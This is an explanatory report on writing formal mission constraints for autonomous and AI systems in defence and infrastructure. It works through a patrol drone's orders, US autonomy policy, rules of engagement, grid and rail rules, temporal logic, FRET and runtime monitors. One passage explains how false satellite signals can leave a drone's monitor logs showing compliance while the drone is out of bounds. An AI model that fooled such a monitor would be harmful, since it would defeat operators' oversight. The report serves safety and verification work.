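# Specifying AI system behaviour within formally defined mission constraints in defence and public infrastructure

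## What a formal mission constraint is

A mission constraint is a limit on how a system may pursue its mission, such as where it may go, when it may act, whose permission it needs or what physical bounds it must respect. Armed forces set such limits on the tasks they give drones, submarines and ground robots, and operators of power grids and railways set them for the software that helps run their networks. Most of these limits are written in prose, in orders, regulations and manuals that people have to interpret. A formal mission constraint states the limit in a language with exact rules, so that a computer can determine whether a given sequence of events complies with it. The tools come from formal methods, a field of computer science concerned with mathematical specification and proof, which chip designers already use routinely.

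### Goals and constraints

Consider an armed patrol drone. Its mission is to watch a stretch of open country and report the vehicles that move through it, and its operator has given it five orders:

1. Stay inside a box 10 km long and 6 km wide.
2. Operate only during a 90-minute window.
3. Release a weapon only on an authorisation no more than 120 seconds old.
4. Begin returning to base within 10 seconds once the link to the operator has been down for 60 seconds.
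5. Do not attack if expected civilian harm would be excessive.

The base lies 3 km outside the box.

The operator's goal is for the drone to find vehicles, which none of the five orders mentions. The orders are constraints on how the drone pursues that goal. A drone could obey all five by circling in the middle of the box with its camera off, but it would find nothing. Following a lorry over the edge of the box might serve the goal well, but it would break a constraint. Goals and constraints together make up the specification, which *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) defines as a description of what a system should do. The paper treats regulations such as the rules of the air as constraints on a vehicle's conduct, and the mission as what remains to specify once the vehicle can respect them.

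Computer scientists make a related distinction between safety properties ("nothing bad happens") and liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). Goals tend to be liveness properties and constraints tend to be safety properties, but not always. The return order, for example, requires the drone to act by a deadline, but it counts as a constraint because returning after losing its link is not the purpose of the mission.

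The distinction also matters in the software that runs a mission. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) proposes mission orders for naval robots with no-fly zones, time limits and permission prerequisites, much like the drone's first three orders. In this scheme, each phase of a mission can report success, failure or "constraint". "Constraint" can mean that finishing the phase would be unethical in the current circumstances, that time has run out, or that the robot cannot determine whether it has succeeded. If a phase could report only success or failure, an attack that the drone rightly abandoned would be recorded as a failure, and a program that retries after failures might well try it again.

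### What "formal" adds

A formal language has a fixed syntax, so a program can tell whether a statement is well formed. Each well-formed statement has an exact meaning that determines which possible courses of events it is true of. Because syntax and meaning are both fixed, checking can be automated.

The building block is the predicate, a statement about the world that is true or false at a given moment. If *x* and *y* give the drone's position in kilometres from one corner of the box, "the drone is inside the box" becomes

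0 ≤ *x* ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ *y* ≤ 6.

The box order requires this predicate to hold at every moment of some period. This requirement can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a stated time. If the drone logs its position ten times a second, a 90-minute flight produces 54,000 entries, and a short program can compare each of them with the four edges of the box. Anyone who runs that program on the same log will get the same result. Proving in advance that no flight will ever leave the box is far harder. Sogokon and colleagues point out that for many interesting systems the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

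Formalising an order also shows what it leaves unspecified. Taken literally, the box order is impossible to obey, because the drone breaks it on the runway and over the last 3 km of every flight home. A human pilot would hardly notice the problem, because a pilot knows what the order is for. A program lacks this context, so someone has to decide whether the order applies only between arrival and departure, or whether the box needs a corridor to the base. They also have to define "operate", because the 90 minutes may or may not include the trip out and back.

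Rules written in plain English can look almost as orderly as formal constraints. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists rules of engagement (orders from military authority on when and how force may be used) for an AI system that guards a checkpoint. Each rule has an identifier and a priority. One language model makes decisions, and a second judges whether they comply with the rules. One rule forbids pursuit beyond the checkpoint perimeter without authorisation. An engineer could quickly turn that into predicates, given a map and a record of authorisations. Another rule prescribes defensive monitoring wherever "intent is ambiguous", but doesn't define which cases are ambiguous. The second model may judge these sensibly, but it does so case by case, and nobody can predict its verdicts from the text of the rule.

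The drone's fifth order has the same difficulty to a greater degree, because no instrument on board measures "excessive". Goals are also often hard to formalise. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) observes that a mission goal in natural language is less specific than the property a proof needs. It recommends using formal methods for limits on the system's overall behaviour, such as which classes of action require prior authorisation. The drone's third order is a limit of this kind.

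### What a guarantee rests on

A claim such as "this drone will never leave its box" depends on the specification, a model of the system, a model of its environment, and sensors that report whether each predicate is true. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verification tool that takes the first three as inputs, written as a property Φ, a system model *S* and an environment model *E*, and checks whether *S* satisfies Φ in *E*. If it does not, the tool usually returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that ends in a violation.

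A system can be proved to meet its specification even if the specification is wrong. Sogokon and colleagues recount an attempt to show that an unmanned aircraft's control system followed the British rules of the air, a document of about 15,000 words. The researchers formalised three short passages, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. Their result holds only if the formulas match the intended meaning of the English and the mathematical model accurately represents the real aircraft.

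That second condition concerns the system model. Suppose the patrol drone in the model turns for home 4 seconds after the software issues the command, but the real aircraft takes 12 seconds because its weapons make it heavy. The proof that the drone starts back within 10 seconds is then valid for the model but doesn't hold for the real aircraft.

An environment model is the set of assumptions about the surrounding world under which a guarantee holds. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that engineers write it down to make those assumptions explicit. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) separates the assumptions about the environment, φᵉ, from the requirements on the controller, φˢ. The controller must satisfy the implication φᵉ → φˢ, which means it must meet its requirements whenever the assumptions hold. An implication is true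 whenever its first half is false, so once the environment breaks an assumption, the controller may break its requirements without contradicting the proof. For example, if the proof that a drone will stay inside its permitted area assumes winds below 15 metres per second, a gust of 20 metres per second can carry the drone out of the area even though the proof is correct.

Weakening the assumptions to fix this creates another problem. An environment model that permits gusts of any strength covers every real gust, but no controller can hold a light aircraft inside a box against all of them, so the tool will always return "no". Seshia and colleagues write that, for cars in city traffic, engineers may be unable even to list the relevant variables, and a model that allows too much produces so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. They suggest looking for assumptions that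 are enough to guarantee the property and that the system can check while it runs, preferably ones a human operator can understand. A component that does this checking is called a monitor.

Sensors connect these constraints to the physical world. Seshia and colleagues note that a property such as "keep a minimum distance from any object" implies a set of sensors, because the vehicle must check the distance for itself. The patrol drone needs a position fix for the first order, a clock for the second, and a trustworthy record of incoming messages for the third. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) shows how proofs depend on sensors, using a robot that searches a grid for a person. Without any assumptions about the outside world, a proof can show that the robot's software will register the person as found. To show that the robot and the person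 really are in the same square, the proof must also assume that the sensors detect people accurately, the motors work, and the person stays put.

Drone incursions into Estonia in 2026 suggest what a failure at this point could look like. On 25 March a Ukrainian drone struck the chimney of the Auvere power station while Ukraine was attacking a Russian port less than 50 km away. Officials and analysts considered Russian jamming and falsified satellite-navigation signals a likely cause, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) reports that by December the Estonian defence minister had counted 39 such drones in the country's airspace that year and six crashes, out of thousands that Ukraine had sent against nearby targets. He also named errors in the drones' settings as a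 possible cause, and it is still unclear which explanation is right. If false signals lead the patrol drone's receiver to place it 4 km west of its true position, the box predicate can stay true while the drone flies over someone else's territory, and all 54,000 log entries may show a compliant flight.

### The operating envelope

The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which an authority has approved a system to work. For the patrol drone, it might cover winds up to 12 metres per second, temperatures above −10 °C and working satellite navigation. The 10 km by 6 km box is specific to this mission and may change tomorrow, whereas the envelope is tied to the aircraft and its approval.

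*Development of a Structured Approach for Establishing Mission Engineering Requirements* (2026) describes how to draw up a "mission envelope table" before anyone has chosen a platform. For close air support, the paper lists the functions a mission needs (reaching the area, coordinating, sensing, deciding, delivering, recovering), identifies what could impede each one, and grades the difficulty as low, medium or high. One entry in the table grades how far coordination depends on people, from autonomous to human-controlled. The paper calls these impediments "constraints", but in this report a mission constraint is a limit on the system's own conduct.

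An envelope should fit inside the environment model. If the proof assumes winds below 15 metres per second and the system is approved for winds up to 12, the operator has some margin. If the proof assumes winds below 12 and the approval extends to 15, a crew could comply with the approval while flying in conditions the proof doesn't cover.

### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

A program that controls part of an electricity grid might have one constraint, to keep the power on every line within that line's limit. If *fᵢ*(*t*) is the flow on line *i* at time *t* and *Lᵢ* is the line's limit, the constraint is |*fᵢ*(*t*)| ≤ *Lᵢ* for every line at every moment. Logically, this closely resembles the drone's box order, since both are predicates that must always hold. The guarantee needs the same four supports, with meters on the lines in place of a position fix.

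The difference is that when the drone meets conditions outside its envelope, or its orders turn out to conflict, it can usually hold fire, turn round and land. The mission fails, but the drone still meets its constraints on force. There are exceptions, since a drone cannot call back a weapon it has released, and an aircraft that comes down over a town endangers the people below.

A grid controller has no fallback comparable to a drone's return home. Demand keeps changing whether or not the controller acts, so if it freezes, a line may overload. If it disconnects the overloaded line, the power shifts to neighbouring lines and may overload them too. Cutting off customers protects the equipment but sacrifices the service it exists to provide. In RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, the economist Ismael Arciniegas Rueda argues that people underestimate the consequences of a grid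 failure, because far more than lighting relies on uninterrupted power. RAND also warns that an AI system could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or other emergency that its training data represent poorly. A drone could stay grounded in such an emergency, but the grid has to keep running, so its specification must state which limit the controller may break when it cannot keep them all.

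### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Both kinds of operator are adopting AI quickly. On 22 July the US Department of Energy announced 278 projects under its Genesis Mission, a national research programme. Several concern running the grid, as POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* describes. One award went to a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks. AI appeals to operators because of its speed. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told the department's summit that the grid can have billions of plausible scenarios, and that operators today analyse only a few.

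A Pentagon memo of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command, which Congress has yet to authorise, is meant to build and sustain unmanned systems rapidly and at scale. Specification may not be keeping pace with these plans. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published answers from officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them at an early stage. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously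 monitor the system after deployment.

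## Collecting the constraints and sorting those that can be formalised

The patrol drone's five orders have different sources. The ban on excessive civilian harm comes from international law. The 120-second limit on authorisations might come from rules of engagement, and whoever planned the flight chose the box and the 90 minutes. An engineer formalising the orders needs to know these sources, because they determine who may change an order and which one takes priority when two conflict.

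### The order of authority in defence

The law of armed conflict ranks first. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take feasible precautions. It also forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the rule on excessive harm as customary law. National law and policy rank next, followed by rules of engagement, the commander's orders and, if they count at all, the supplier's contract terms.

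Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009), in *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, explain how the upper layers fit together. Rules of engagement may tighten the legal limits but never loosen them, and some nations tolerate less incidental civilian harm than the law would allow. Let *L* be the set of actions that international law permits, *N* the set that national law and policy permit, *R* the set that the rules of engagement permit and *O* the set that the commander's orders permit. The drone may then do only what lies in

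*L* ∩ *N* ∩ *R* ∩ *O*.

A lower authority can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it.

Rules of engagement are also separate from mission goals. According to Cole and colleagues, they authorise or limit the use of force, the positioning of units and the use of particular capabilities, but they do not assign missions, which commanders give in separate operation orders. The handbook contains a numbered menu of rules that staff can adapt, including series on where units may go, on zones and on identifying targets. An engineer could organise a library of formulas in the same way.

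Members of a coalition often have different rules, and a program that enforced all of them at once would permit only what every member permits. The handbook warns against this lowest common denominator and recommends negotiation. Secrecy is also a problem. Almost all the handbook's reviewers believed that real rules of engagement must be classified, and the released copy of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) still has its SECRET marking. A contractor's engineers may therefore have to formalise rules they cannot read. They could supply templates with blanks for cleared military staff to fill in.

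### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), already has something of this form. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It requires both kinds to complete each engagement within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

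The directive limits the time and area of the engagement but gives no figures for either. The drone's first two orders don't supply them, because they limit only its flight. A drone inside its box could fire at a lorry that crosses the boundary before the missile lands. To comply with the directive, the specification needs a further predicate about the point of impact.

The requirement to stop or ask also interacts with the drone's other orders. When the link is down, the drone cannot ask, so it can only stop. But if the link fails just after the operator authorises a strike, the drone must turn for home within 70 seconds, while the authorisation stays valid for 120. For at least 50 seconds, the third and fourth orders together allow the drone to fire while it flies home, when no one can cancel the strike. Each order looks sensible alone, so someone has to read them together to notice the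 gap.

The third order also leaves out a detail that determines whether the directive requires a senior review. The drone is semi-autonomous if each authorisation specifies a particular lorry, but if the drone can choose which vehicle to hit, it is an autonomous weapon, and three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Authorising attacks on "any tank of this model" would not avoid the review, because the directive does not count a type of target as a specific group. The directive exempts some other systems, such as supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming materiel. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need, and the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Secretary to give notice of such waivers.

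The directive requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". When the department issued the current version, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular system.

Some of the directive's requirements are ethical principles, such as "traceable" and "governable", that still need to be turned into "concrete, testable requirements". The directive gives that job to the department's research office and its chief AI office. The chief AI office's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete.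 The department's separate responsible-AI tenets have less force than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the Government Accountability Office's review, told KJZZ that they are in a memo rather than a department instruction.

### Texts under revision

Several of these texts are changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to work from. Annual revisions would make formal specifications harder to maintain, because each formula would have to record its source edition and someone would have to recheck it after every change.

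Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons are "geographically delimited in use" and warned that weaker safeguards risk friendly fire and civilian harm. The directive is less firm than he suggests, because the commander's intentions determine how tight its limits are.

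CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for a broader revision of the directive, covering both the drones and the software that picks targets and assigns drones to them. This matters for where engineers attach a constraint. If one program chooses targets for forty drones, a check on each drone could confirm that every attack followed an instruction and still miss that no person had chosen any of the targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

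The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine, the manual on how US forces decide what to strike. It approved the new version in April without releasing it, but Bloomberg reporters saw it and NDTV carried their account. A chapter on the future describes systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a human initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, which is compatible with the chapter because the official was describing current systems. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them, so it gives engineers nothing new to formalise.

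The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never been clearly defined, but adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate, and the system would have to keep records of its target-selection data and logic. An inspector can far more easily check whether a record exists or a stop command works than whether a level of judgement was appropriate. The draft would also forbid AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. As of July it was still a committee text.

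Britain's Ministry of Defence has a broader directive, JSP 936 of November 2024, which covers all its AI, armed or not. It deals mainly with process and responsibility, so limits such as geographical boxes and time windows have to come from elsewhere. Drafts from the United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have included limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, duration, geographical scope and scale, and much of that could be written as predicates. The negotiating group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. States there decide by consensus, so a single government can block a binding text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons altogether.

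### Whether a supplier may set limits

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disagreed about whether a supplier's terms belong on the list of constraints. Anthropic's tools ran on the Pentagon's classified networks and supported operations in Iran. According to NDTV, the company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

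The claim about reliability resembles an aircraft maker's limit on wind speed, in that the supplier knows the product and states where it stops working dependably. The claim about human decisions is instead a view on how armed forces ought to fight, and it could hold even if the model made no mistakes.

The government's case rests on accountability and availability. The June memorandum does not name Anthropic, but it bases trust on a chain of command that runs from the democratic process to the people who carry out a mission. It also requires confidence that AI tools will be available when needed. An unelected company that can withdraw a tool during an operation could endanger the soldiers who depend on it. CSIS similarly argues that the government should own the software that coordinates drones, to insulate it from "CEO-level decisions".

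The memorandum applies this position to every supplier. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reads this as an order to terminate contracts with companies that wish to limit government use of their products. The memorandum's text is narrower, because a company that only wishes for a limit has not yet shown a repeated pattern of conduct. The privacy group EPIC objects to the whole approach, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

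The clause on suppliers' powers would also give trouble to anyone who tried to formalise it. It tells agencies to ensure that no company has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system, disable it, degrade it or materially modify it, and the words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" follow the last item. Let *P* mean that a company can prevent use, disable or degrade, *M* that it can modify, and *A* that the government knows and approves. The clause could forbid either of these:

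- (*P* or *M*) and not *A*
- *P*, or (*M* and not *A*)

Suppose a supplier, with the Pentagon's agreement, builds in a component that blocks certain strikes. The first formula allows this and the second forbids it. The first seems the more sensible policy, since the second would stop the government from accepting a safeguard it wanted, but the punctuation is compatible with either formula.

The reliability claim belongs in the specification no matter who has the authority. The government can overrule a supplier about who makes the final decision, but a model that misidentifies one vehicle in fifty will still do so after the contract changes. Any guarantee about the drone has to allow for that error rate.

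### The order of authority in infrastructure

Grid and railway operators work under similar layers of statutes, technical codes, safety standards and operator procedures. In Britain, 2002 regulations require the electricity supply to stay within 1% of 50 hertz. The Grid Code, which sits below them, sets technical conditions for those who connect to the network. Railways have signalling rules and a rule book at the same level. Safety standards such as IEC 61508 limit how often a protective function may fail, and the operator's procedures set out, for example, who may switch a line back on after a repair.

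Measurable terms appear at different levels in infrastructure law than in defence. The law of armed conflict contains few numbers, and most of the drone's figures come from orders far below it. Infrastructure law can contain exact numbers at the top level, alongside broad judgements such as the British duty to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Many of its rules oblige the operator to keep the service running, so the list needs an order of priority too.

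The EU's AI Act adds constraints for AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, which it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must manage the systems' risks, design them for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and organisations that use them must keep the automatic logs for at least six months. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that fall under EU safety law. Railway equipment comes mainly under separate railway legislation, and the Act exempts systems used solely for military purposes.

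Public bodies also have to record who may lift a rule. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised US Department of Homeland Security policy that lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions. The officer must document the technical and operational reasons and cannot set aside law or governmentwide policy. In a formal specification, a rule that can be waived becomes "the limit holds, or a valid waiver is in force". The system then needs a trustworthy record of waivers, just as the drone needs a trustworthy record of authorisations.

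### A sorting test

Once the constraints are on one list, an engineer can sort them by asking two questions about each predicate. The first is whether an instrument or a dated record could settle it within a known error. If so, the predicate is measurable (class one). If not, the second question is whether competent people would agree on the answer once they had all the facts. If they would, the predicate depends on classification (class two), so a developer can collect examples, have people label them, and measure how often a system gives the same label. If people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer, the predicate needs a value judgement (class three).

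A rule belongs to the class of its hardest predicate, though splitting a rule and treating the parts separately often helps. The table shows the test applied to the drone's orders and five infrastructure rules. The error figures are illustrative.

| Rule | Class | Sensor or record | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone: stay inside the box | One | Satellite-navigation receiver | About 10 m; no limit if someone falsifies the signals |
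| Drone: operate only in the 90-minute window | One | Onboard clock | Under 1 second per flight |
| Drone: release a weapon only on an authorisation at most 120 seconds old | One for its age; two for matching the target | Message log and clock; camera | Delayed or forged messages; the wrong lorry |
| Drone: begin returning within 10 seconds once the link has been down for 60 | One | Radio's record of missed signals | A stray signal can restart the count |
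| Drone: no attack if expected civilian harm would be excessive | Three | Camera and intelligence reports for who is present; none for "excessive" | People out of view; disagreement about the balance |
| Grid: keep the current on a line within its limit | One | Current meter | 1% of the reading |
| Rail: stop before the end of the track that signalling has cleared | One | Wheel-rotation counter, corrected at beacons | 5 m plus 5% of the distance since the last beacon |
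| Rail: let no train onto a level crossing while a person or vehicle is on it | Two | Radar and camera with a classifier | Missed people; false alarms from animals or litter |
| Grid: when cutting supply, disconnect hospitals and other vital sites last | Two | Register of customers that staff classify in advance | Outdated entries; patients on ventilators at home |
| Rail: reduce risk to track workers so far as is reasonably practicable | Three | Accident and cost records; none for "reasonably practicable" | Sparse data; disagreement about how much to spend |

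For measurable rules, the usual remedy for error is a margin. If the drone's position can be wrong by 10 metres, the program checks a box 10 metres smaller on every side:

0.01 ≤ *x* ≤ 9.99 and 0.01 ≤ *y* ≤ 5.99.

A line with a limit of 600 amperes and a meter accurate to 1% needs an alarm at about 594 amperes. A train that passed its last beacon a kilometre ago may be 55 metres from the position its counter shows, so it must aim to stop at least that far short. These margins work only while the measurement error stays within its bound, which is why false satellite signals are so damaging.

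Classification errors are harder to allow for. Suppose the rules of engagement allow the drone to attack only military lorries, and its classifier correctly labels 95% of them but also labels 2% of civilian lorries as military. If 1,000 lorries cross the area and 20 are military, the classifier will correctly flag 19 of those and wrongly flag about 20 civilian lorries. The drone could follow the formula "attack only if the label is military" every time, and about half the lorries it attacked would be civilian. A stricter threshold would flag fewer civilian lorries but miss more military ones. The engineer has to specify an error rate for the predicate, measured on the mix of traffic the drone will meet, and someone with authority has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

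Sometimes people can do the classifying beforehand. Staff at an electricity company can decide which customers are vital, so that the controller only has to look them up in a register during an emergency. Armed forces similarly put hospitals on a list of places not to attack. This makes the controller's check simple, but its result depends on the list being accurate.

People dispute whether any formula could settle a value judgement, but designers can write a measurable rule that sends the question to a person. The drone's third order partly does this for the fifth, if the officer who authorises a strike must first weigh the expected harm. A program can then confirm that a named officer recorded a decision within the last 120 seconds, but not that the decision was right or that it still holds if a school bus has since turned onto the road.

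Authorities can also replace the judgement with a stricter rule, such as "do not attack if any civilian is within 200 metres". A system can check this rule by classifying people and measuring distances, with a measurable error rate. However, the drone will hold fire in some cases where an attack would have been lawful. A fixed allowance, such as "no more than two expected civilian deaths", is riskier. Two deaths could be lawful in an attack on a missile launcher about to fire on a city and plainly excessive in an attack on an empty supply lorry, yet both attacks would pass the check.

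## Writing the constraints in a formal language

The predicates in the drone's first four orders describe single moments, but the orders also involve time. The box order covers the whole flight, the authorisation order concerns the previous two minutes, and the lost-link order sets a deadline ten seconds ahead. Temporal logic adds the terms needed to express these time conditions.

### Always, eventually and until

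Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes a trace, which is a sequence of moments with a record of which predicates are true at each one. Its formulas combine predicates with "and", "or", "not", an arrow → for "if … then", and four operators for time. At any moment of the trace:

- G *p* ("always") is true if *p* holds now and at every later moment.
- F *p* ("eventually") is true if *p* holds now or at some later moment.
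- X *p* ("next") is true if *p* holds at the next moment.
- *p* U *q* ("until") is true if *q* holds now or at some later moment, and *p* holds at every moment before that.

Nesting the operators gives further meanings. G F *p* means that *p* keeps recurring however long the trace runs, as when a patrol must keep revisiting a point. G (*p* → F *q*) means that whenever *p* happens, *q* happens then or later. Sogokon and colleagues call this the response pattern.

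Even short formulas can go wrong. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, consider a robot with orders to visit "the kitchen and the office", from someone who wants it to go to the kitchen first. An expert might write

F (kitchen and F office).

This requires the robot to be in the kitchen at some moment and in the office at some later one. Now suppose the robot goes to the office, then the kitchen, then back to the office. The formula is true of this trace, because an office visit follows the kitchen visit, yet the robot visited the rooms in the wrong order. The formula demands an office visit after the kitchen but doesn't forbid one before it. The repair adds the missing prohibition:

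F (kitchen and F office) and ((not office) U kitchen).

The robot must now stay out of the office until it has reached the kitchen, so the office-first trace fails at its first step. The robot may still enter the kitchen several times before going to the office, and ruling that out takes another clause.

LTL describes one course of events at a time. It therefore cannot express "it must always be possible for the drone to reach its base", which is about flights the drone could make but may never make. Sogokon and colleagues point to computation tree logic for such requirements, because it has operators for "on every path" and "on at least one path". LTL can also put events in order but cannot measure the time between them, so "F returning" (the drone eventually returns) is true even if the drone turns for home an hour late.

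### Deadlines, measurements and the past

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to continuously varying quantities and to deadlines in seconds. Its predicates compare a function of the measured signals with zero, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains. The constraint at the western edge of the box is therefore written *x* ≥ 0, and the constraint at the eastern edge 10 − *x* ≥ 0.

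Each time operator also has an interval. "Eventually *p*", with an interval from *a* to *b*, is true at time *t* if *p* holds at some moment between *t* + *a* and *t* + *b*. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) defines "always *p*" as "not eventually not *p*" over the same interval. When the interval starts now, F≤10 *p* is shorthand for "*p* within 10 seconds", where F means "eventually".

The authorisation and lost-link orders look backwards, so they need operators for the past:

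- O≤*b* *p* ("once") is true if *p* held at some moment in the last *b* seconds.
- H≤*b* *p* ("historically") is true if *p* held at every moment of the last *b* seconds.
- *p* S≤*b* *q* ("since") is true if *q* held at some moment in the last *b* seconds and *p* has held ever since.

Past-time operators suit monitors because a monitor can evaluate them immediately from the log, whereas a formula about the next ten seconds may stay undecided until they have passed. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes robot monitors that use past-time operators. FRET, a requirements tool from NASA, produces two versions of each requirement, one with only future operators and one with only past operators. The program that generates the monitors uses the past version.

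### Patterns and structured English

Few people who write orders could write these formulas. Menghi and colleagues offer a catalogue of 22 ready-made patterns, derived from 245 mission requirements that they extracted from 306 robotics papers. Each pattern has a name, a description and a template formula. The "ordered visit" pattern includes the kitchen-and-office repair. The drone's order to stay inside its box is an example of "global avoidance", G (not outside).

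The team then tried the patterns on 436 requirements from existing robot software. Two members who had helped build the catalogue labelled each requirement independently. The patterns could express 370 of the requirements, but the two labellers agreed on the patterns for only 112. At least one of them found another 102 ambiguous. For the remaining 156, neither saw any ambiguity, but they read the requirements differently and chose different patterns.

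A pattern can also nearly fit a constraint. "Past avoidance" would express the requirement that authorisation come before release as (not release) U authorised. After one authorisation, this formula would let the drone fire at any time for the rest of the flight. A drone that never received an authorisation and never fired would also violate the formula, because U requires its second condition to become true eventually.

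FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, takes whole sentences in a restricted English called FRETISH. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe its seven fields: the scope (the modes in which the requirement applies), a condition, the component, the word "shall", a probability, the timing and the response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The lost-link order might read:

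*upon link_down_60 Drone shall within 10 seconds satisfy returning*

FRET looks up this combination of scope, condition and timing in a table of templates, fills in the predicates and returns a formula. The 2025 work expanded the table from 160 templates to 560. It checked the new ones by generating random models, using a separate program to determine whether each model should satisfy the requirement, and comparing the answer with the formula's result.

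Small changes in wording can change the meaning of a FRETISH requirement. "Upon" triggers the response when the condition becomes true, while "whenever" triggers it at every moment the condition is true. If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", so without "within 10 seconds" the sentence above would permit the hour-late return. FRET's editor displays an explanation and a diagram beside each sentence, which gives the writer a chance to notice such mistakes.

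Writing in FRETISH can also bring out requirements that nobody had written down. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes an aircraft engine controller for which an industrial partner, Collins Aerospace, supplied 14 requirements in plain English. After discussing them with the company and studying 20 test cases, the team had 42 formal requirements. However, FRETISH has no words for "every" or "some", so a rule about each of forty drones would need a workaround, such as the extra variables the team used for an inspection rover.

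A mission language must also let the planner leave some choices open. Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström (2013), in *High-level Mission Specification and Planning for Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems using Delegation*, give the example of an aircraft that may scan an area from any height between 30 and 50 metres and choose among several landing sites. Constraints allow this because the aircraft may do anything its formulas don't rule out.

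### The drone's orders as formulas

The **box order** is the simplest:

G inside,

where "inside" is the box predicate with its 10-metre margin for position error.

The **window order** needs a definition of "operate". Let "active" mean that the camera or the weapon is switched on, and let *c* be the number of minutes since the window opened. Then the order is

G (active → 0 ≤ *c* ≤ 90).

Under this definition, the drone may fly out before the window opens and return after it closes, provided its camera and weapon are off.

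The **authorisation order** looks back 120 seconds:

G (release → O≤120 authorised).

"Authorised" should be true at the moment the officer issued the message. If it were true on arrival instead, a message that spent five minutes in transit would count as new. The formula still permits a strike after the officer has changed their mind. It also leaves open the gap from the previous section, in which the drone could fire on its way home while nobody could reach it. "Since" handles cancellations, and a check on the link closes the gap:

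G (release → (link and ((not cancelled) S≤120 authorised))).

One authorisation still permits any number of shots within its two minutes. If the officer means each message to permit only one shot, the formula needs another clause.

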